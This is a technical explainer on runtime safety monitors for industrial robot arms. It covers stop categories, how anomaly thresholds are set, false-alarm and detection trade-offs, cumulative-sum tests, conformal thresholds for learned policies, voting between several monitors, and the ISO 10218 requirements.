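# Stopping a Robot When Its Motion or Actions Look Abnormal: Runtime Monitors, Thresholds and False Alarms

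## How a monitor stops a robot

A runtime monitor is a program or circuit that checks a machine while it works and can stop it. On a factory robot arm, the monitor reads positions, speeds and forces many times a second and stops the arm when they leave the range that the manufacturer or user has defined as normal. Driverless vehicles, chemical plants and robots controlled by neural networks use similar monitors. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for US workplace inspectors, gives the basic reason for monitoring industrial arms, which is that they make fast or powerful movements through a large space around their base and people work near that space.

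The program that moves the arm through its task does not normally meet the requirements for a safety function, according to *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV). Manufacturers therefore put a separate protection system above it, typically with two processors that check each other's data, so that a single fault does not disable the stop.

### From sensor to standstill

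In an arm that carries parts in a straight line from a conveyor to a tray, for example, each joint has a sensor (an encoder or resolver) that measures its angle. The controller calculates the joint's speed from the change in angle between readings. It can estimate the torque (turning force) at the joint from the motor current, since torque rises with current. It can also subtract the measured position from the commanded one. The difference grows when something drags on the arm or a brake sticks.

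When a robot arm moves its tool in a straight line, the path may run close to a singularity, a posture in which two or more joints line up and some joint must turn very fast to keep the tool on its path. *Protective Stop Service Note* (2020), from the robot arm maker Universal Robots, lists the resulting jump in joint speed among the causes of automatic stops. If the tool travels at 0.5 metres per second and its line passes one metre from the vertical axis on which the whole arm turns, the base joint never needs more than 0.5 radians per second, or about 29 degrees per second. If the line passes 10 centimetres from the axis, the joint has to reach 5 radians per second, about 286 degrees per second, at the nearest point. The tool's own speed stays the same throughout this velocity spike, so a monitor that checks only tool speed would not raise an alarm.

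The monitor turns its readings into an anomaly score, a number that grows as the robot's behaviour departs from normal. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In the simplest case, the score is the joint speed and the threshold is a fixed speed, say 180 degrees per second. In the example, the base joint crosses that threshold about 0.15 seconds before it reaches its peak speed.

Other scores take more calculation. A common one is the residual, the difference between what a model predicts and what the sensors measure. If an operator enters a payload of 2 kilograms but the gripper holds 4, an arm at one metre's reach needs about 20 newton-metres more torque at the shoulder than the model predicts. That difference appears as a residual even though nothing has touched the arm. This is why payload is among the first settings Universal Robots tells users to check when an arm keeps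 stopping. Choosing a threshold for such a score is a separate statistical problem.

A trip is an alarm that stops the machine and holds it stopped until someone resets it. The arm takes time to stop, which DGUV divides into a reaction time and a braking time. During the reaction time, the signal is transmitted, the controller processes it, and the relays and brakes switch. This time hardly varies. The braking time depends on the load, the speed and how far the arm is stretched out. For one example arm at full load and full speed, the main axes overran by 17 to 63 degrees, depending on the axis, the extension and the type of stop. In the singularity example, a reaction time of more than 0.15 seconds would let the base joint reach its full speed of 286 degrees per second before braking began.

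How the arm restarts depends on why it stopped. If a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening) stopped the arm because somebody reached in, motion may resume automatically or after a manual reset, according to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*. If the controller stopped the arm because it detected a fault, the company's service note requires a trained person to find the cause and then restart the arm deliberately. The company prohibits programs that reset such stops automatically, and says that an application with daily stops of this kind "is designed incorrectly".

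### Stop categories, protective stops and emergency stops

The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately, and the mechanical brakes bring the joints to rest. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the arm under control, normally along the programmed path, and the power goes off once the arm stops. A category 2 stop also uses controlled braking, but the power stays on and the motors hold the arm in position.

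Cutting the power looks like the safest choice, and it depends on the fewest parts. It also wears the brakes, and DGUV counts that wear as a loss of safety in itself, because the next category 0 stop relies on the same brakes. Their temperature and dirt affect the stopping distance too. A category 1 stop spares the brakes but needs the drive electronics, which are not normally built to safety standards. If the electronics fail just as the stop begins, the arm may coast or even accelerate. DGUV considers that unlikely, though not impossible, and the usual remedy is a safety timer that cuts the power after a set interval whatever the electronics have done. Newer controllers also check that the speed is actually falling as it should. (On some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, loss of power is itself the danger.)

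An arm can restart sooner after a category 2 stop because it still has power. After a category 0 or 1 stop, the operator has to power it up again, according to *Stop Category*, a page from the manual of the Korean manufacturer Rainbow Robotics.

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, while the safety system triggers a protective stop automatically. The international standard for industrial robots, as reproduced by the OPC Foundation, describes a protective stop as one that halts motion for safeguarding and "retains the programme logic to facilitate a restart". Protective stops are meant for routine use, whereas Universal Robots says emergency stops should not be part of the daily routine. After an emergency stop, DGUV requires a separate start command before the arm moves again, so releasing the button must not restart it.

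Manufacturers use the term "protective stop" differently. Universal Robots' service note uses it only for stops that the controller triggers on a fault, and the company usually calls a stop triggered by a light curtain or scanner a "safeguard stop". Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* uses "protective stop" for the stop that external equipment triggers. The wider sense, any stop that the safety system triggers by itself, covers both uses.

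The stop category is separate from who or what ordered the stop. On Universal Robots' arms, an emergency stop is category 1 and a safeguard stop is category 2, while a breach of a safety limit leads to category 1 or 0. DGUV allows category 2 for a protective stop only if the safety system monitors the standstill, because an arm under power could start to move again. After a collision, an arm that froze on contact could keep a hand pinned, so Doosan's arms can instead give way to the outside force for 0.25 seconds and then hold their position under monitoring, according to Doosan Robotics' *User Manual*.

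### What counts as abnormal

The velocity spike is one of three broad kinds of abnormality that monitors look for. Another is movement outside the operating envelope, the permitted range of positions, speeds and forces. For position, OSHA distinguishes the maximum space that the arm and its load can reach, the restricted space that limiting devices confine the arm to, and the operating space that the program uses. Suppose a fence stands where the base joint would be at 90 degrees, and the arm can overrun by 30 degrees when it brakes from full speed. The monitor then has to trip at 60 degrees, because a trip at 89 degrees, though a correct alarm, would come too late to keep the arm from hitting the fence.

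The remaining kind of abnormality is an action out of order. An arm that loads a lathe moves the blank into the chuck, waits for the chuck to clamp, opens its gripper and withdraws. If a faulty signal makes the gripper open before the chuck has clamped, the blank falls. Every joint angle, speed and torque may still be within its usual range. To catch the error, a monitor needs a list of the steps and the conditions required before each one. Its score can be as simple as 0 for a permitted next step and 1 for any other.

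Many monitors on factory arms use fixed limits. Doosan Robotics lists joint angle, joint speed, tool position, tool speed, force, momentum and mechanical power among the monitored quantities, and the user can set the type of stop for each. A limit on joint speed needs no model of normal behaviour. It applies whatever the task, and an engineer can test it by exceeding it. Collision detection needs a model of the arm's mechanics to tell an outside force from the arm's own weight and inertia, but it doesn't need a model of the task.

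Anomaly detection needs a model of normal behaviour, which engineers write down or a program learns from recorded runs. In *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) distinguish three meanings of "anomaly". A reading can be extreme, meaning above a threshold; isolated, meaning far from nearly all other readings without being especially high or low; or inconsistent with a trusted model. They give the example of an auditor comparing firms' incomes and taxes. A very large firm has extreme figures for both, but the auditor finds nothing wrong if its ratio of tax to income matches that of the smaller firms. Similarly, a shoulder torque of 40 newton-metres in a robot arm may be ordinary when the gripper is full and a sign of trouble when it is empty. A fixed limit of 60 newton-metres would raise no alarm in either case, but a model that takes the load into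 account could tell them apart.

However, the model holds only under certain assumptions. Gupta and colleagues describe a robot built for flat floors that suddenly has to work on a slope, where its model of normal behavior no longer applies. They write that the detectors of the time did not monitor such assumptions.

An anomaly is not always dangerous, and Gupta and colleagues stress that a robot can behave anomalously often without ever failing. OSHA notes that complex programs commonly contain movements so rare that they may surprise people nearby, and a model trained on a few days of recordings could misclassify these movements as faults. A robot can also be dangerous while its readings are normal. If a maintenance worker stands in the usual path of an arm moving at its usual speed, the readings stay normal until the arm touches him. In that case, the only protection is a sensor that detects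 what is around the robot, or a limit low enough to make contact harmless.

Some states are neither clearly normal nor clearly risky. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a driver who takes the engine to its red line. Doing so for a moment may mean nothing, but the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that something is wrong. They suggest that a monitor should track how long a risky state lasts or how often it occurs before triggering an emergency stop. This suppresses brief false alarms but delays the stop. A monitor that takes 100 readings a second and waits for ten bad ones in a row reacts about a tenth of a second later.

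### How to score a monitor

Each run either contains a real fault or does not, and the monitor either stops the robot or lets it continue. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 runs, of which 20 contain a real fault.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal run (20) | Correct detection: 18 | Missed detection: 2 |
| Normal run (980) | False alarm: 49 | Correct silence: 931 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal runs that set off an alarm, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The missed-detection rate is the share of abnormal runs that don't set one off, here 2 of 20, or 10%. Only 18 of the monitor's 67 alarms were real, because normal runs are so much more common than abnormal ones. If each run lasts 30 seconds, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about six false alarms an hour, and the machine's manufacturer may regard one stop a day as a sign of bad design. A false alarm that stops a machine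 in service is called a nuisance trip. Gupta and colleagues point to evidence that frequent false alarms lower operators' trust in robots, and they warn that adjusting the alarm threshold to eliminate false alarms can also suppress a true alarm that occurs only once.

Detection latency is the time from the onset of the abnormal event to the alarm. If a part begins to slip from the gripper at 12.00 seconds and the alarm comes at 12.15, the latency is 150 milliseconds. If the arm needs another 0.4 seconds to stop and the part flies off at 12.50, the alarm came too late to stop the arm in time and should be counted as a missed detection. An evaluation that ignores time would count it as a success.

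Researchers often report a single figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three abnormal runs score 9, 6 and 3 and four normal runs score 1, 2, 4 and 5, the abnormal run scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs (four each for the runs with 9 and 6, and two for the run with 3), so the AUROC is 0.83. With a threshold of 5.5, this monitor raises no false alarms but misses one of the three abnormal runs. With a threshold of 2.5, it catches all three but also stops half of the normal runs. The AUROC is 0.83 whichever threshold is used, so a factory can't use it to work out how often the monitor will stop its line.

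Monitors are evaluated in very different ways, and the same design can do well in one evaluation and badly in another. A mathematical guarantee limits false alarms on runs that resemble the recorded ones, but doesn't cover a new floor or a new gripper. Design analysis shows how rarely the stopping circuit should fail, not whether the chosen limit is right. Laboratory and benchmark tests measure actual performance, but only on faults the experimenters thought of, and often on recordings in which the robot was never stopped. Simulated trials include the stop, but its consequences are simulated too. In an attack test, an adversary chooses the fault to keep the monitor's anomaly score low. Accident investigators mostly see cases in which the monitor acted too late or not at all, while service records include stops but seldom the faults that went unnoticed. A monitor can therefore achieve an AUROC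 of 0.95 on a benchmark and still be switched off by plant operators within a week, without either result being wrong.

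## Theory: what a threshold fixes and what it leaves open

Raising a threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed faults, so the best setting depends on how harmful each kind of error is. An engineer who knew this, how often faults occur, and what readings to expect with and without a fault could calculate the best threshold directly.

### The threshold that costs least

Suppose that a monitor takes one reading, x, in each cycle of an arm's work, and that a share p of the cycles contains a fault. Write f1(x) for the probability density of the reading in a faulty cycle (roughly, how often readings near x occur) and f0(x) for its density in a normal cycle. Among the cycles with a reading near x, faulty and normal ones then occur in the proportion p·f1(x) to (1 − p)·f0(x). Letting them all run costs p·f1(x) times the cost of a missed fault. Stopping them all costs (1 − p)·f0(x) times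 the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

f1(x) / f0(x) > [(1 − p) × cost of a needless stop] / [p × cost of a missed fault]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the reading is with a fault than without one. The right side is the ratio of expected costs. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result cited in the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), supports the same form of test without any costs. For a single reading and a given limit on false alarms, no other test misses fewer faults than one that compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold, so the costs only determine where to set that threshold.

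If a torque residual follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 newton-metres, centred on 0 in normal cycles and 6 in faulty ones, the likelihood ratio of fault to normal at a residual of x is e^(1.5x − 4.5). If a needless stop costs €50, a missed fault costs €20,000 and one cycle in 1,000 is faulty, the monitor should trip when this ratio exceeds about 2.5. That puts the threshold at 3.6 newton-metres, where the monitor stops about 3.6% of normal cycles and misses about 12% of faults. If only one cycle in 100,000 is faulty, the required ratio rises to 250 and the threshold to 6.7 newton-metres, and the monitor misses 63% of faults. This is still the cheapest setting, because a lower threshold would cost more in needless stops than it saved in missed faults.

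Engineers can rarely use this formula because it needs f1, the distribution of readings during faults. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) explains that failure data are missing for robots run by learned policies (neural networks that turn camera images into movements) because producing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and because the range of possible failures is too wide to collect and label. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) notes that the few labelled anomalies available typically don't represent all the relevant kinds.

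Wenger and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated normal motions of a robot swarm and used the negative likelihood of each observed motion as its anomaly score, so rare motions score high. This is mathematically equivalent to assuming that faults are spread evenly over all possible readings. The assumption fails when a fault produces ordinary readings. For example, a force sensor stuck at a typical value would get a low score indefinitely.

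A simpler practice is to set the threshold at the mean of the normal residuals plus a multiple of their standard deviation. *Improving Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Dynamic Threshold*, by Aghaei Attar, Fabarisov and colleagues, reviews such rules and proposes one that adjusts the multiplier between 2 and 10 as data arrive. They injected faults into sensor data from an exoskeleton prototype and compared methods by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of faults detected. Their rule scored 84.7%, against 67.8% for a fixed rule based on the normal distribution. They acknowledge that the F1 score gives false alarms and missed faults equal weight, which is reasonable for a general comparison but not for setting up a particular machine. In the torque example with one faulty cycle in 1,000, assuming equal costs would put the threshold at 7.6 newton-metres, and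 the monitor would miss nearly 80% of faults, although each costs 400 times as much as a stop.

### From one sample to an hour of operation

A monitor on a robot arm takes many readings per cycle, and each one can trigger a false alarm. At 1,000 samples a second, it takes 3.6 million an hour. A false-alarm probability of one in a million per sample therefore produces 3.6 false alarms an hour, or about 29 in an eight-hour shift. The "three sigma" limit from quality control, three standard deviations on either side of the mean, gives one false alarm in 370 samples on average, or one every 0.37 seconds at this sampling rate.

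Limiting false alarms to one in 30 days of continuous running requires a false-alarm probability of about 4 in 10 billion per sample. If the residuals are normally distributed, the threshold is then a little over six standard deviations above the mean. A few hours of recordings are not enough to check such a small probability, and real residuals often have more extreme values than the normal distribution predicts, so the calculated threshold is best treated as a starting point for trials on the machine.

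The simplest way to track how long a risky state lasts, as Gupta and colleagues suggest, is to require several consecutive samples above the threshold. Suppose that a monitor takes 1,000 samples a second and that each normal sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. If the monitor trips on a single sample, it would raise about 3,600 false alarms an hour. The chance that three given samples in a row all exceed the threshold is one in a billion, so requiring three would reduce the rate to about one false alarm every 278 hours.

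Waiting for three samples in a row above the threshold adds only two milliseconds if the fault is large enough to push every sample over it. The delay is much longer for weaker faults. If each sample has a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, the first exceedance comes after 10 samples on average, but three in a row take about 1,100 samples, or 1.1 seconds. The monitor will always miss a jolt that lasts only two samples.

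The gain depends on the samples being independent, and at 1,000 samples a second they seldom are. An arm that vibrates ten times a second stays near the peak of each swing for many milliseconds, so a second high reading usually follows the first. If 1 in 1,000 samples still exceeds the threshold, but each exceedance has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the exceedances come in about 720 separate bursts an hour, and 64% of the bursts last at least three samples. The rule that would give one false alarm in 278 hours with independent samples then gives about 460 an hour. An engineer can avoid this error by counting the bursts in recordings of normal operation instead of multiplying probabilities.

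Persistence rules also have a different effect when they are added to a single-sample limit instead of replacing it. Quality engineers sometimes add a rule that raises an alarm after several readings in a row on one side of the mean. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, such rules detect small shifts sooner but make false alarms much more frequent, because each added rule can raise false alarms of its own.

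### The cumulative-sum test

A small, lasting shift, such as extra friction from a worn bearing, may never push a sample over a high threshold. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test that adds up small deviations until they become significant. Let z_t be the reading at time t, measured in standard deviations from the normal mean. The monitor keeps a running score

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

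and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. At each step, the allowance k pulls the score down, so ordinary scatter keeps it near zero. Since the score can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't build up a credit that a later fault would first have to use up.

Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect. This choice comes from the likelihood ratio. If the mean of a normal distribution moves up by d standard deviations, the logarithm of the ratio for one reading is d·(z − d/2). Apart from the constant factor d, summing these logarithms is the same as summing z − d/2, so k is d/2.

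In the textbook chapter's example, the mean of a series of random readings rises by about 1.3 standard deviations from the eighth reading onwards. The calculation below uses k = 0.5, h = 5 and readings rounded to two decimals.

| Reading | z | z − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | −2.46 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.64 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | −1.45 | 0.68 |
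| 6 | −0.03 | −0.53 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 8 (shift begins) | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 4.99 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.92 (alarm) |

No reading comes near three standard deviations, so a single-sample limit at that level raises no alarm. The highest reading of all, the fourth, is a normal one. The cumulative sum crosses its threshold on the fifth reading after the shift began. (A second sum, with the signs reversed, watches for downward shifts.)

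Statisticians measure how often such a test gives false alarms by its average run length, the mean number of samples before an alarm when nothing is wrong. Multiplying this by the time between samples gives the mean time between false alarms. The chapter compares the average run lengths of the two tests when both are set to detect shifts in either direction.

| Shift in standard deviations | Single sample, limit 3 | Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
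|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum has fewer false alarms than the single-sample limit and detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast. The single-sample limit is faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, and engineers often run both tests together, according to the chapter. On a robot, the single-sample limit is better for detecting a collision, and the cumulative sum is better for detecting gearbox wear.

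A run length of 465 samples means a false alarm about every four hours if the monitor takes one reading per 30-second cycle, but about every half second at 1,000 readings a second. Fast sampling therefore needs a higher h, which delays detection. According to Xie and colleagues, when false alarms are rare, the average delay in samples is roughly the natural logarithm of the run length between false alarms, divided by the average log-likelihood ratio per sample after the change. For a shift of one standard deviation, that average is 0.5. One false alarm in 30 days at 1,000 samples a second means 2.6 billion samples between false alarms, whose logarithm is 21.7, so the delay is about 43 samples, or 43 milliseconds. A single-sample limit with the same false-alarm rate would take about two hours on average to react to this shift. Because the delay grows with the logarithm, making false alarms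 a thousand times rarer adds only about 14 milliseconds.

Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that the worst-case delay of Page's test comes close to the shortest possible as the required time between false alarms grows, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other test has a shorter worst-case delay for the same required time between false alarms, as *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) recounts. Both results assume that the samples are independent and that the distributions before and after the change are known, so applying them requires the same fault data as the cost formula. If the real shift differs from the one used to set k, the test still works but is no longer guaranteed to be the fastest. If the samples are correlated, false alarms can be far more frequent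 than the calculation predicts.

A constant error in the model makes this test raise false alarms much more often. Suppose an operator enters a slightly wrong payload and all residuals are 0.5 standard deviations too high. The table shows that, with a shift of that size, the cumulative sum raises a false alarm after 38 samples on average instead of 465. The average for the single-sample limit falls less, from 370 samples to 155. Raising k to 1 solves the problem, but it also makes the test slow to detect real faults of similar size or makes it miss them.

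The time between false alarms varies widely around its mean. For a single-sample test with a mean of 30 days, the chance of a false alarm within the first three days is nearly 10%. Restarts need a different setting, because the repair may not have worked. The textbook chapter describes restarting the score at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 samples to 6.4, while the run length between false alarms drops only from 465 to 430.

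### How many alarms are real

Real alarms become a still smaller minority when faults are rarer than the 20 in 1,000 runs assumed earlier. Suppose that one cycle in 1,000 contains a fault, and that the monitor detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cycles. In 100,000 cycles there are 100 faults, of which it detects 95. It also stops 999 of the 99,900 normal cycles. Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 9%. In general, by Bayes' theorem,

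share of real alarms = p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·a]

where p is the share of faulty cycles, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate.

When the event a monitor looks for is rare, most of its alarms can be false even if it is 95% or 99% accurate. People tend to expect most of the alarms to be real because they overlook how rare the event is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. It assumed a site with a million log records a day and two attacks, each leaving traces in ten records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 records, 66% of alarms would be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% would lower that share only to 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would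 be real, even with perfect detection.

The same holds for the robot. If the monitor detected every fault, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. If it kept its 95% detection rate and cut false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of normal cycles, the share would rise to 49%. Reducing false alarms therefore gives operators much more reason to believe an alarm than detecting the last few faults does.

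How many false alarms operators tolerate is less certain. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and turned to studies of plant control rooms, which seemed to indicate that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. Operators can't ignore a monitor that stops the robot automatically, but they can raise its threshold or bypass it.

Stopping can be the right response even when most alarms are false. With 95 real alarms to 999 false ones, stopping for every alarm is worthwhile as long as a missed fault is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a needless stop. A fault that could injure someone easily meets that condition, but one that only spoils a cheap part probably doesn't. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the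 signals makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course. A robot has less time to wait, since a slipping part may fall within half a second, but it could slow down on a first alarm and stop on a second.

### Thresholds from recorded normal runs

Conformal prediction sets a threshold using only recorded normal runs, and it doesn't assume that the scores follow a Gaussian distribution. Römer and colleagues use it for robots that run on learned policies. With ten recorded successful runs, the procedure goes as follows.

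1. Calculate the anomaly score at every time step of each run.
2. Keep only the highest score of each run. Suppose that the ten maxima, in order, are 3.1, 3.4, 3.6, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2, 4.5, 4.7, 5.2 and 6.0.
3. Choose the largest acceptable probability of a false alarm per run, δ.
4. Multiply 11 (the number of runs plus one) by 1 − δ and round up. The result is the rank of the maximum that becomes the threshold.

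For δ = 20%, step 4 gives 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the threshold is the ninth value, 5.2. For δ = 10%, it gives 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the threshold is 6.0. For δ = 5%, the result rounds up to 11, but there is no eleventh value. Only an infinite threshold would meet the limit, and a monitor with that threshold would never raise an alarm.

The rule assumes that the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the ten recorded ones. Its maximum is then equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of being the highest. Ten runs therefore can't guarantee a false-alarm probability below 1 in 11, or 9.1%. At that probability, a robot that does 120 runs an hour could have nearly 11 false alarms an hour. To guarantee an average of no more than one in an eight-hour shift of 960 runs, the engineer would need 959 recorded runs.

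A constant threshold can miss early failures when scores rise and fall during a run. If the score usually peaks while the robot inserts a part, that peak determines the threshold, and a robot that goes wrong early can have an unusual score and still stay below it. Römer and colleagues observed that scores are often lowest at the start, so they also use a band that changes with time. The engineer averages the scores from five of the ten runs at each time step, then finds the largest deviation from that average in each of the other five runs. Suppose these deviations are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. The threshold at each moment is then the average plus the largest deviation, 1.4. If the average is 1.0 at the start and 4.0 during insertion, the threshold is 2.4 at the start and 5.4 during insertion. A score of 3 at the start would raise an alarm, whereas the constant threshold of 6.0 would let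 it pass. A scaling function can also make the band wider in the phases where scores vary more. The band's guarantee is weaker, however, because only five runs determine its width. By the same ranking argument, it can't guarantee a false-alarm probability below 1 in 6.

Both versions use the worst moment of each run, so their guarantee covers the whole run. If each time step instead had its own limit, such as the value that 99% of normal scores stay below at that step, 63% of normal runs would exceed a limit at least once over 100 independent steps. Römer and colleagues also tried a threshold of this kind and state that their guarantee doesn't apply to it.

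They prove that a new successful run has a probability of at most δ of ever raising an alarm, provided it is independent of the recorded runs and comes from the same distribution. This means the task, policy, robot and surroundings must be the same. The proof also requires separate data for training the score and setting the threshold. Römer and colleagues used one set of runs for both and acknowledge that the guarantee then doesn't strictly hold, but report that this worked well in their experiments.

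The bound also holds only on average over the sets of ten runs the engineer might have recorded. A particular set may happen to contain only low scores. With the highest of ten maxima as the threshold, there is about an 11% chance that the robot's true false-alarm rate exceeds 20%.

The proof does not cover the detection of failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a guarantee on detection would require failure data. A monitor with random scores would satisfy the same bound on false alarms but detect failures only by chance. Only experiments can show whether a score rises before failures. The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, for example when a new lamp is installed, the gripper wears or the policy is updated, and the threshold does not indicate when this has happened.

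### Combining monitors

In the example with one faulty cycle in 1,000, only 9% of a single monitor's alarms were real. If the robot stops only when a second, independent monitor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the share rises to 90%. But more faults go undetected, because the robot keeps running if either monitor misses one.

Suppose each monitor raises a false alarm with probability p and misses a fault with probability q, independently of the others. If either of two monitors can stop the robot, the false-alarm probability is 2p − p² and the miss probability is q². If both must agree, the false-alarm probability is p² and the miss probability is 2q − q². With three monitors and a majority vote, a false alarm requires either exactly two monitors to be wrong, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or all three, with probability p³, for a total of 3p² − 2p³. The miss probability is likewise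 3q² − 2q³. The table uses p = 1% and q = 5%.

| Rule for stopping | False alarms in normal cycles | Missed faults | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.25% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.75% | 90% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.73% | 77% |

A two-out-of-three vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single monitor, provided that the monitors err independently and each is wrong less than half the time. The figures assume this independence, but monitors on the same robot often share an encoder, a power supply or a model of the arm. If a shared encoder slips on its shaft, all the monitors that use it receive the same wrong angle.

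If a tenth of each monitor's errors have a cause that affects all three monitors at once, the majority vote's false-alarm probability rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%, and its miss probability from 0.73% to about 1.1%. Improving the individual monitors then helps little, because the shared errors remain, at 0.1% for false alarms and 0.5% for misses. Some forms of dependence can make the vote worse than a single monitor. If false alarms always came from exactly two monitors at once, with each of the three pairs equally common, the vote would raise a false alarm in 1.5% of normal cycles, although each monitor did so in only 1%.

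Some bounds on false alarms hold even when the monitors aren't independent. A rule that stops the robot only when both monitors raise an alarm can't trigger more often than either monitor does, so it keeps the conformal guarantee of each, as Römer and colleagues prove. If either monitor can stop the robot, the false-alarm probabilities may add up, so an engineer who wants a combined limit of 10% can set each monitor's limit to 5%.

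Römer and colleagues tested both rules with two scores, one for unfamiliar camera images and one for uncertainty in the planned movements, which they note are not independent. With constant conformal thresholds, requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds detected 59% of failures and raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs. Letting either score raise the alarm increased these rates to 93% and 57%, in the direction the formulas predict. Both false-alarm rates exceed 10%, the loosest limit in these tests, but most of the test runs took place under deliberately changed conditions, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

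An engineer can use records of normal runs to test whether two monitors' false alarms are independent. If each monitor raises a false alarm in 100 of 10,000 normal runs and the alarms are independent, both should do so in about one run. A dozen such runs would show that the false alarms share a cause. The same test for misses requires recorded faults, which robot records seldom include. With 20 recorded faults and a 5% miss rate, each monitor would miss about one fault, which is too few to tell whether the two monitors miss the same faults.

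## Design analysis: certified limits on speed, position and distance

Recordings of robot faults are scarce, but manufacturers have good failure data on relays, contactors and processors. Safety engineers therefore certify a monitor by analysing its parts. They give it a simple limit to enforce, such as a maximum joint speed, and calculate how often the hardware could fail in a way that leaves the robot running when it should stop.

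### Limits on speed, position, force and standstill

IEC 61800-5-2, the standard for electric drives with built-in safety functions, defines the usual names for these functions. Safe Torque Off removes the motor's turning force and corresponds to a category 0 stop, while Safe Stop 1 and Safe Stop 2 correspond to categories 1 and 2. Safely-Limited Speed and Safely-Limited Position keep a joint's speed and position within set limits. Safe Operating Stop monitors a powered joint that should be still. If the joint is allowed to drift half a degree, a tool one metre away from it can move about 9 millimetres before the monitor cuts the power.

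No single limit covers every movement. A limit on tool speed misses the velocity spike described earlier, and it can also miss a fast elbow. If the tool is 10 centimetres from the arm's axis of rotation and moves at 250 millimetres per second, an elbow 50 centimetres from the axis moves at 1,250 millimetres per second. Only a limit on joint speed or elbow speed would detect this.

The calculation can also leave out part of the motion. An arm on a rail may move its tool at 0.25 metres per second relative to its base while the base travels at 0.5, so the tool can pass a worker at 0.75. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, robot manufacturers now have to explain to installers how the robot's limits apply to external axes such as the rail.

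A force limit depends on a model of the arm. The wrongly entered payload in the earlier example produced an error of 20 newton-metres, which at one metre's reach looks like a push of 20 newtons. A 100-newton limit would then trip at a real force of 80 newtons in one direction and 120 in the other. Doosan Robotics lets users choose one response to excess force for zones that people share with the arm and another for zones where it works alone.

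### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and new editions of both parts appeared in February 2025. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot as a product. It includes clauses on monitoring speed limits and standstill and on limiting stopping time and distance, and a binding annex specifies how manufacturers measure that time and distance. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the complete installation, including the gripper, workpiece and surrounding machinery.

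Part 2 also took over most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share their space with people. The method for calculating the distance between robot and person is now in a binding annex, and the limits on contact force and pressure are in a non-binding one. The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be safe to share. To illustrate this, ISO contrasts a small, harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of tissues.

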